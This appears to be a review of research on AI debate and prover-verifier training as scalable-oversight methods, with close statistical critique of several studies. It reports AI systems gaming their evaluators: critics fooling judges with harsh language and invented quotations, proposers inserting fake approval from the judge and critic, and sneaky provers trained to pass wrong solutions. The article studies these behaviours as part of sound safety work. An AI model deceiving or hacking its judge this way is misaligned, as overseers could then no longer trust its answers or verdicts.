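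### Five pairings and one explanation

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Among their first five pairings, both conditions held for the three that gained from debate and failed for the two that did not. The two null results are fairly informative because their intervals exclude gains above about four points.

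Five pairings are too few to establish the explanation, and the team presents it as a hypothesis. A measure unrelated to the gains would still have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The team also considered other measures, such as the judge's own ability and the gap between a model's skill at checking and at solving. If they had tried four unrelated measures, the chance of at least one matching the results would be about one in three. Both conditions failed in the same pairings, so we can't tell from the data whether debate needs both. Both failures were on code, while two of the three successes were on puzzles.

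The comparison is also partly circular. In the successful pairings, judges scored within three points of the critic after seeing its opinion. If a judge ends up with the critic's score, its gain over judging alone equals the critic's initial lead over the judge, whether the judge checked the critic's claims or copied them.

The evidence on whether judges do their own checking is mixed. In a review of transcripts, the judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 31% of its correct verdicts after debates and 82% after consultancy. Yet in their later post, Elasky and colleagues say the judges are probably rubber-stamping the critic. The large Qwen pairing's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which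 may explain some of that drop.

The test with a larger judge is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison across pairings, because the team deliberately reduced the critic's lead while keeping the debates the same. The gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. But more than half of that fall came from rewording the prompt, with both models unchanged, so the critic's lead depends on the prompts as well as on the models' abilities.

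The gpt-oss result on maths suggests that a better critic is not the only reason debate can beat consultancy. The judge scored 75.0% when it saw only the solution and 72.7% when it also saw the critic's opening, so the critic seems to have added nothing useful, yet debate still beat consultancy. The judge and critic in every pairing also come from the same model family and may share blind spots, so a critic from another family could give different results.

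### Advisers that may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a cooperative format called disagreement resolution. They collected 620 cases in which two adviser models gave different answers to a hard multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. In debate, each adviser defended its first answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the advisers looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. The experiment tested all 12 combinations of two adviser pairs, three datasets and two weak judges.

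| Format | Judge's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two advisers who never interact | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten conditions, and the difference was significant in eight of them. Debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random, and in eight conditions it did worse than independent advice.

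In the cooperative format, the judge rarely affected the outcome. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always trusting the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. The format therefore mainly tests whether two fairly honest models can correct each other. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it would not protect against dishonest ones.

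They also report that the effect reverses with stronger judges. They added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each dataset by how well each did alone. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 367 questions. If the judge was right under one format and wrong under the other on a third of the questions (an assumed figure), each difference would have a standard error of about three points. Disagreement resolution probably helps weak judges more than strong ones, but there is little evidence that debate is better for strong judges.

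Other studies disagree on which judges benefit from debate. In the experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, the weakest judge gained nothing. On code, the weaker Qwen judge gained more than the stronger one. Results for the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested ranged from clear gains to large losses on the same debates. Each study compared debate with something different, so we can't predict the result from the judge's ability alone.

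### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Best-of-N imitates how training would make debaters better at winning, without changing any weights. A model writes N arguments, and a program or another model picks the one most likely to convince the judge.

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N and a similar method to create 20 debaters of different skill, and rated them by Elo, the system used to rank chess players. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, whereas more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. But the 20 debaters came from only four models, and the choice of model affected persuasiveness most, so the trend is much weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a weaker relationship, mainly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge. Choosing the best of four arguments made their debaters more persuasive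 but did not noticeably improve the verdicts.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, applied the idea to both players at once. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, given the arguments about it.

The selection starts with the critic. To imitate a critic that has had m attempts, the method puts more weight on the critiques that leave the judge least convinced. The weighted average of the judge's estimates becomes the solution's value. To imitate a proposer that has had n attempts, the method ranks the N solutions by value, with the best at rank N. The probability that the best of n random draws has rank r is

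(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the top ten together have an 89% chance. The outcome measure is the proposer's accuracy, the probability that the selected solution is correct. Khan et al. and Kenton, Siegel et al. instead measured the judge's accuracy.

This procedure takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500 per question, so the main experiments used only 28 questions. Ten were programming problems, and the rest were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. To leave room for improvement, Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of eight attempts.

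Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the judge became more approving, which is called judge hacking. Adding a critic prevented that fall. Adding rebuttals further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. On programming and puzzles, but not on the proofs, debate also did better than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra thinking.

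The choice of difficult questions could have influenced these results, so Arcadia Alignment repeated the analysis on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved on some but not all of 50 attempts. The general pattern was the same, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on the puzzles. This makes question choice a less likely explanation for the pattern, but the new questions came from the same three tests, so the repeat doesn't establish whether the pattern extends to other tasks.

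Selecting the critic's strongest critiques made almost no difference compared with using its ordinary output. If this held in training, developers could save money by training only the proposer. But Arcadia Alignment calculated bootstrap intervals on the programming problems by resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, and these were too wide to show whether optimising the critic helps, hurts or has no effect.

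By a rough calculation, an estimate near zero from ten questions would rule out a 20-point gain from a stronger critic but not a five-point one. This assumes that the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of ten points, which gives a 95% interval of about seven points either side of the estimate. Stronger selection also adds noise, because picking the best of ten puts most of the weight on a few critiques. The 50 critiques then carry about as much information as nine or ten equally weighted ones.

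The ordinary critic was also hard to improve on, because the method averaged the judge's estimates over all 50 critiques of a solution. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest ones added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. In training, a proposer might face only one critique of each solution, which could be unusually good or bad, so the null result may not apply there.

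Best-of-N also treats each question separately and can only choose among answers the model already writes. In training, a model can learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others. The model trained by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did this when it began to impersonate its judge.

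## Experiments that train debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, on the theory that a model that learns to win debates will also learn to give better answers. Only experiments that train debaters can test this. Each training run produces one model, however many debates that model has, and the main experiments so far have between one and four runs of each method.

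### Trained debaters and hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions from QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the story each question was about. The team first trained the judge, a copy of GPT-4 Turbo, to imitate human judges, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

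They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts. The model writes two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, and the debate continues separately from each. Suppose the judge ends with confidence C₁ in the speaker's answer after the first speech and C₂ after the second. Training then moves the model's preference for the first speech towards

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₁ − C₂))).

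With γ = 7, if one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and another leaves it 50% confident, the model should prefer the first about 80% of the time. The debaters' training does not use the answer key.

The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate. To find out why, the team compared debate with three forms of consultancy.

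| Format | What the judge reads | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who defends the wrong answer half of the time | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72 |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75 |
| Debate | A debater for each answer, who can reply to the other | 77 |

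Giving the judge arguments for both answers accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Replies seem to add very little, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which debaters can't reply to each other.

Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the four-point rise. Their test set had 433 questions, so four points is about 17 more correct verdicts. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a sign test would give a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Their test must therefore use more information than one verdict per question, probably by combining several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). Those checkpoints all come from one training run, so the p-value is evidence about that model and not about debate training in general.

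The one-turn experiments provide the best evidence that the training itself made a difference. One-turn debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and they differ only in how the speakers were trained. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. But each method was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could explain the gap.

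The team also tuned the two methods separately. They set γ to 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy, and lowered the learning rate only for the second round of debate training, after finding that a lower rate did not help the consultant. This tuning is reasonable, but the paper gives the normal rate as 10⁻⁵ and the lower one as 5⁻⁵, which is higher. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the intended value or look for it in the published code.

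Earlier experiments by the same team give another reason for caution. The team built 16 debaters of different skill from four models, using best-of-N selection and, for one model, DPO. Each debater gave one speech. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, but the trend was nearly identical in double consultancy, where no speaker had trained against an opponent. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38). In the later experiments, one-turn consultancy again showed a positive trend, but was too noisy for the trend to be significant. So it remains unclear whether judges benefit from debate training in particular or from better speakers in general.

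The first attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning found no clear benefit. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained Claude 2 to write opening statements for both answers to QuALITY questions. The debaters became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not rise noticeably with their skill. Training the judge as well, using the answer key, raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite similar training, so the trained judge had learned to evaluate arguments, not just more about the questions. This gain is evidence for training judges, but not for training debaters against a fixed judge.

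### Better answers from a worse judge

In all three of these projects the experimenters assigned the answers, so they could not test whether debate training improves a model's own answers. Two projects from 2026, one by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues and one by Wells and colleagues, could test this because they used the proposer and critic form on maths problems.

Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as both proposer and critic. They compared two-turn and four-turn debate with RLVR and with a proposer that had no critic and was rewarded only by the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, RLVR did best, followed by debate and then the proposer without a critic, as the team had expected. When the Qwen model was the judge, the methods performed too similarly to rank. Each result comes from a single seed, and the team had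 spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's, so the order is only weak evidence that debate helped.

In four-turn debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In some debates it first agreed with the proposer and then called the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

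The proposer can still learn from such a judge, because training compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects nearly everything but rejects correct solutions slightly less often, correct solutions still earn a higher reward on average.

Kenton and colleagues measure the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Call the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts TP and FP, and the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects FN and TN. Then

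MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The three hypothetical judges below each read 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Accuracy | MCC | Gap in acceptance rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 69 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 89% | 0.71 | 72 |
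| Fooled by the proposer | 75 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 78% | 0.30 | 12 |
| Fooled by the critic | 15 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 39% | 0.19 | 16 |

The second judge has respectable accuracy even though it approves almost everything. Both fooled judges have a poor MCC. But the last column is closer to what the proposer learns from, and there the judge fooled by the critic does slightly better than the one fooled by the proposer. A falling MCC is a good warning of judge hacking, but it isn't enough to predict whether the proposer's answers will get worse.

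### Why the two maths experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while its MCC fell, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer kept its accuracy.

| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
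| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder part of the MATH dataset | Proprietary, similar to AIME |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Any length |
| Critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Runs of each method | 1 | 3 without a critic, 4 with one, 1 of RLVR |
| Judge during debate training | Got worse | Stayed stable for much longer |
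| Proposer without a critic | Improved | Improved, then declined |

Kenton and colleagues mainly blame the easier problems in the Qwen experiment, which left both the proposer and the critic with little to learn. They think this is also why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model started slightly below the judge's 66.7% accuracy and had a lot left to learn. This explanation makes sense, because when a critic has little left to learn about finding errors, most of what it can still learn is persuasion. The token limit also complicates the Qwen results, because the proposer may have improved partly by learning to fit its solutions within the limit.

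The length of the critiques may matter just as much. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 768 tokens is over 500 words, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When they tried debate without word limits, their critic also learned to win by fooling the judge. Both teams therefore found that a critic with plenty of space tends to hack the judge, but their results for the proposer differed. Accuracy rose in the Qwen runs and collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without limits, according to a post they wrote about their work.

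### What the 0.9987 measures

The highest accuracy on validation problems, which the model doesn't train on, was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% for RLVR. The reported probability of 0.9987 that debate has a higher peak than training without a critic depends on treating every answer as a separate observation.

For each run, Kenton and colleagues found the short stretch of training with the highest validation accuracy. They pooled each method's answers from those stretches and calculated a probability distribution for its accuracy. With k right answers out of n, the distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which is very close to a bell curve when n is large. The published interval bounds imply that n was about 9,600 for the baseline and 6,600 for debate. The standard errors are then 0.45 and 0.54 points, and the difference of 2.11 points has a standard error of 0.70. The difference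 is three standard errors from zero, which gives a probability of 0.9987 that the two accuracies differ in the observed direction.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated answers make this figure overconfident, but the size of the effect depends on numbers they don't report. If each problem had eight answers with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 times larger, the standard error would rise to about 1.5 points, and the probability would fall to about 0.92. Averaging the answers to each problem first would correct the overconfidence. If both methods faced the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would also recover some of the lost precision.

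### The comparison with runs as the unit

A comparison of the two training methods has only three baseline runs and four debate runs to work with. If both methods have the same run-to-run standard deviation s, the 95% t interval for the gain is

2.11 ± 2.57 × s × √(1/3 + 1/4) = 2.11 ± 1.96s.

The 2.57 comes from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom (seven runs minus two averages). The published table pools the runs, so s is unknown.

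| Run-to-run standard deviation | 95% interval for debate's gain, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 to 5.1 |
| 2.0 | −1.8 to 6.0 |

The interval excludes zero only if s is below about 1.1 points. Most spreads that other teams have measured in language-model training are that small, so the gain may well be real. But s includes noise from testing as well as from training. If the answers were independent, testing noise alone would produce a spread of about 0.9 points between runs with this many answers each. The standard deviation from training would then have to be below about 0.6 points for the interval to exclude zero. Testing noise would be smaller if every run answered the same problems.

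A test that makes no assumption about the distribution of scores can't reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level with only seven runs. There are 35 ways to divide seven runs into groups of three and four, so even if all four debate runs scored higher than all three baseline runs, the p-value would be 2/35, or about 0.057.

The four debate runs also each used a different configuration. Three had different word limits, and the fourth had a different prompt for the critic. A gain that holds across changes in settings is more useful than one that depends on a single word limit. But because each configuration ran only once, the experiment did not measure how much debate training varies when only the seed changes.

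### Choosing the peak and measuring it on the same answers

Kenton and colleagues used the same validation answers to find each peak and to measure its height, so all three published peaks are probably too high. If the bias were the same for all three, it would cancel out in the comparison, but there are two reasons to expect a larger bias for debate.

Each debate run contributed only about 1,600 answers to debate's peak, compared with about 3,200 for each baseline run, so the debate measurements are noisier. Debate also stayed near its best accuracy for a long time, while the baseline rose and fell, so debate had more chances to produce a high measurement by luck.

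As a rough example, suppose true accuracy is flat near the top, and each baseline run has three independent measurements there while each debate run has ten. A single measurement would have a standard error of about 0.8 points for the baseline and 1.1 for debate. Choosing the highest would then add about 0.7 points to the baseline and 1.6 to debate, so about one point of the 2.11-point gain would come from selection. The real figure could be much lower, especially if successive measurements reused the same problems. The team could remove this bias without new training by finding the peak on half of the validation problems and measuring it on the other half.

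In another respect, comparing peaks favors the baseline. Stopping training at the peak requires an answer key, and debate is meant for tasks that don't have one. Training past the peak by mistake would reduce accuracy much more with the baseline than with debate.

### Forty-five per cent of the gap

The paper's headline figure is a performance gap recovered of 45%. This is the share of the distance between the baseline and RLVR that debate closed:

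(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

The baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the upper end comes from a single RLVR run. Small changes in any of the three accuracies change the fraction a lot.

| Change to one accuracy | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| RLVR one point higher | 37% |
| RLVR one point lower | 57% |
| Debate one point higher | 67% |
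| Debate one point lower | 24% |
| Baseline one point higher | 30% |
| Baseline one point lower | 55% |

A one-point error in the debate accuracy would change the ratio most, but the RLVR accuracy is the least certain because it comes from a single run. Changing it by up to two points in either direction puts the ratio anywhere from 32% to 79%. If all three methods had a run-to-run standard deviation of exactly one point, Fieller's method would give the ratio a 95% interval of about 15% to 88%.

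Kenton and colleagues expect RLVR to vary less than the other methods because an answer checker is more consistent than an AI judge. That is plausible, but the seed still affects which answers the model tries. Their run may also not show RLVR's best performance. Its training reward began to fall about 40% of the way through, and reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems, which suggests overfitting. A better RLVR run would raise the ceiling and so lower debate's share of the gap.

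The percentage also depends on where the gap starts. If the untrained model scored 66% (an assumed figure, just below the judge's 66.7%), the baseline's peak recovered 59% of the gap between that score and RLVR's, and debate's peak recovered 77%. Debate's two-point advantage at the peak is easier to interpret than any of these percentages.

### The baseline's decline

The evidence that the baseline gets worse with training is much stronger than the evidence for the two-point gain. Kenton and colleagues saw judge hacking in all the single-player setups they tried, including ones with a weaker judge, a smaller dataset, solutions in numbered steps, and a judge who compared two solutions. In one version, they told the proposer to give wrong answers. During training, it first learned to ignore this instruction and solve the problems, then learned to hack the judge. The same failure under so many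 conditions is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seed, even though these are not repeats of one experiment.

The transcripts show how the failure happens. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters in order to the top of a pile, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Late in training, a proposer without a critic assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed, so the right answer is 704. The proposer's solution then included made-up approval from the critic and the judge, and the real judge accepted it.

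As such tricks spread, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The hacking also carried over to new problems. When the team trained on only a fifth of the data, the model trained with RLVR improved on its training problems but got worse on new ones, whereas the baseline's ability to convince the judge suffered much less. Hacking may carry over better than mathematical skill because the judge makes the same error on every problem, while a given skill helps with only a few.

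If all three baseline runs declined and none of the four debate runs did, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 35, or about 0.03. That would be stronger evidence than any ranking of the seven runs' peaks could provide. It would indicate that the two training setups behaved differently, but not which part of the setup was responsible.

Models trained without an opponent don't always decline, though. In the Qwen experiment, the proposer without a critic kept improving, although those runs were probably short. Faults in a setup can also cause a decline. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on human feedback became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for that experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. On QuALITY, the program had cut the stories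 so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer, and the model that gave the rewards never saw the stories.

Chandna and colleagues corrected both faults, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they reintroduced the missing-text fault but kept the other changes, the model learned almost nothing but didn't hack the reward. So the original result depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

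The Gemini experiment doesn't have these faults, because both the proposer and the judge see the whole problem. But its baseline might decline less if the judge could recognise comments written to look like the judge's own, and nobody has tested that. Kenton and colleagues did instruct the judge to ignore persuasive language, with little success.

### A slower learning rate for debate

Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and Kenton and colleagues do not describe a baseline trained at that lower rate. This is the most important gap in the experiment because a lower rate slows hacking as well as useful learning.

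Some of debate's apparent stability could be slow learning. Debate trains at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, so by a crude measure, a whole debate run changes the model about as much as the first 25% of a baseline run. By 30% of the way through the baseline runs, the proposer was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. Debate also spends half of each batch training the critic, which slows the proposer's learning further.

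There is some evidence against this explanation. The debate runs plateaued about 40% of the way through. When the team matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other, later versions no longer consistently beat earlier ones after that point, which suggests that both players had stabilized. Slow learning also doesn't readily explain why debate reached a higher peak, if it really did. But a baseline trained more slowly would also spend longer near its own peak, so the plateau alone doesn't rule the explanation out.

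The experiments with a weaker judge have a similar problem. The judge stayed more accurate in a three-turn debate, where the proposer could reply to the critique, than in a two-turn debate without a reply, and both did better than no debate. Kenton and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that extra turns help. But the program trains only one randomly chosen turn of each debate, so the proposer's first solution gets all of the training in the no-debate baseline, half in the two-turn debate and a third in the three-turn debate. The judge was thus more accurate in the methods that trained the first solution less.

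Running a baseline at the lower rate for four times as many steps would largely answer the question. If it still declined, the critic would explain most of debate's stability. Comparing the methods at points where their proposers had moved equally far from the starting model would help too, because it would also account for the proposer's smaller share of training in debate.

### Debate with short critiques

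The result depends on the word limits as well as the critic. Without the limits, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models probably does this by default. Their positive finding therefore applies to debates with critiques of at most 150 words. The four runs they analysed do not include the failed preliminary runs.

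Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Each limit was tested in one run, which is enough to rule out a dramatic difference in accuracy but not a difference of a point or two. The experiments don't show where between 150 words and no limit the training starts to fail, or whether that point would change with a stronger judge.

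Even short critiques were often poor. Many pointed out real gaps in a solution, but others complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side regardless of the truth, and they would use only the proposer's first solution after training. On this view, a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. But the word limit that controls the critic's tricks may also prevent it from explaining subtle errors, which a weak judge most needs help to find.

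It is also unclear how much the critic's training contributes. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, results were no better than the baseline's, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train both players. The best-of-N experiments had found almost no benefit from optimising the critic, though they were too small to rule one out. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic against a fixed proposer. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may change its verdicts too rarely, or give verdicts that are too inconsistent, for a critic to learn honest persuasion from them.

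A developer without an answer key would have to choose a word limit without knowing the proposer's accuracy. Some failures would still be easy to notice, such as a critic that wins almost every debate, but a critic that misleads the judge on one problem in ten would be much harder to detect. Carro and colleagues, writing after both maths experiments, call debate a promising way to train models but say that preventing players from exploiting the judge is an open challenge.

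## Prover-verifier training

Kenton and colleagues trained the players in their debates but not the judge, so a trick that had fooled the judge kept working. Prover-verifier training retrains the judge, here called the verifier, on solutions that fooled earlier versions of it. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that if a small verifier could check a model's solutions, people would find them easier to check too. They call this ease of checking "legibility".

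### One round of training

The team split its maths problems into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, so that no problem trained both. Each round then has four steps:

1. The starting prover and the provers from earlier rounds supply solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them right and half wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the small verifier learns to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
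3. A fresh copy of the large prover works on the other half of the problems. Its prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to that role.
4. The new prover's solutions join the mixture for the next verifier.

No weights carry over between rounds, so only the verifier's training data changes.

Suppose a problem x has a right solution z⁺ and a wrong solution z⁻. The verifier gives each solution a score V, and training minimises the average of

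−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)) + λV(x, z)²,

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The first term is small when the right solution scores well above the wrong one, and the second keeps scores close to zero. The published formula lacks the minus sign, which would train the verifier to prefer wrong solutions, so this is presumably a misprint.

For the prover, let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch, which contains solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let q be 1 if the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it does not. The reward is

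R = (2q − 1)V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

For example, a helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first and third are right. The average score is 0.5, so the rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The third solution is right, but the verifier found it less convincing than the second, which is wrong, so it gets a lower reward.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, under which a solution that suits the prover's role always earns more than one that does not. This worked less well than the original reward, and the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1. The two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could probably score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics.

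Training succeeds if the helpful prover writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness) and the verifier rejects wrong solutions from any prover of the same kind (soundness). Nobody can test every possible prover, so the team counted how many training steps a sneaky prover needed before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer find wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

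### Why the verifier should move first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of prover-verifier training in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* and analysed which versions of the game lead to a reliable verifier. Their prover always argues for "yes" on a yes-or-no question, and the verifier tries to answer correctly. They looked for equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. If one player moves first, it takes into account how the other will respond.

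| Order of events | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses a strategy before the prover does and before the problem appears (2 versions) | The verifier is reliable |
| Both choose at once, before the problem appears (1 version) | The verifier may be reliable, or it may ignore the prover |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then the problem appears (1 version) | The prover's messages carry no information |
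| The problem appears before the verifier chooses (4 versions) | The verifier gives the right answer to that problem without learning to check anything |

The third row follows from the prover's loss, which is −log of the probability that the verifier answers "yes". Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of the problems. If the prover's messages reveal which half, the verifier will never answer "yes" on the other half, and the prover's loss becomes infinite. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier's best response is to answer "yes" with probability 1/2, and the loss is only one bit. A prover that moves first therefore minimizes its loss by revealing nothing.

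In Anil and colleagues' simplest game, the prover sends a message about a single bit. They proved that when both players learn at once and the verifier learns much faster, the players reach a reliable protocol from any starting weights that give every message some probability. When the prover leads, the players reach the uninformative outcome from any such start.

Initialisation mattered more in a larger task, where the prover directs a verifier with a limited view to a coloured plus sign in an image. Pretraining the prover for 100 steps to solve the task alone made the later game much faster, but continuing until the prover stopped improving made the results worse.

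To test the verifiers, the team froze them and trained the prover further or optimised its messages directly. Verifiers trained in the game kept a precision of at least 0.99, meaning at least 99% of their "yes" answers were right, while those trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero.

These results show that the game can produce a robust verifier, but not how often it does. On the single-bit task, Anil and colleagues trained until the verifier succeeded and did not report the number of runs. On the image task, they used four seeds and reported the best run at its best checkpoint. They gave no intervals for either task. If training worked in only one run in three, four runs would still include at least one success about 80% of the time.

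The theory also assumes that a perfect verifier exists. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) constructs a problem with a valid proof protocol where reaching the verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding such a protocol. Language models rarely check anything perfectly, so the theory supports the order of training more than it supports any particular trained verifier.

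### Ten seeds and a weak baseline

Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier question the prover over several turns. In one experiment, small networks judged whether two graphs had the same structure. In another, GPT-4o argued about Python programs and GPT-4o-mini decided whether they were correct. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug.

The error bars show one standard deviation across ten seeds, not a confidence interval. With ten runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends only about 0.72 standard deviations on either side. If two methods have the same spread, a difference of about 0.94 standard deviations between their averages is significant at the 0.05 level, even though the error bars overlap.

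The appendix confirms ten training runs per protocol for the graph task but doesn't give the number for the programming task. For the programming task, the researchers also sampled ten conversations per test program, so it is unclear whether that task's error bars show variation between training runs.

On the programming task, a verifier that questioned the prover was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. Much of this advantage seems to have come from a flaw in the lone verifier's training, which kept only the examples where its verdict was right. For example, if it saw 100 correct programs and 100 buggy ones, accepted 20 of the correct ones and rejected 95 of the buggy ones, 83% of the examples it learned from would be rejections, although half of the programs were correct.

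Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answer during training. The lone verifier's accuracy rose a lot, while average accuracy with a prover changed little. For every protocol, the correction also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. More seeds would not have revealed the problem, because every baseline run had the same fault.

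### From small verifiers to human readers

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Over five rounds, new sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool the verifiers. After the first round, none of three kinds of attack fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three fooled the smaller verifier until round 4.

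The team chose the mixture of old and new solutions partly based on whether the smaller verifier became more robust from round to round, so that verifier's improvement is partly a result of selection. They used the same mixture for the larger verifiers without further tuning, which makes the larger verifiers' robustness better evidence.

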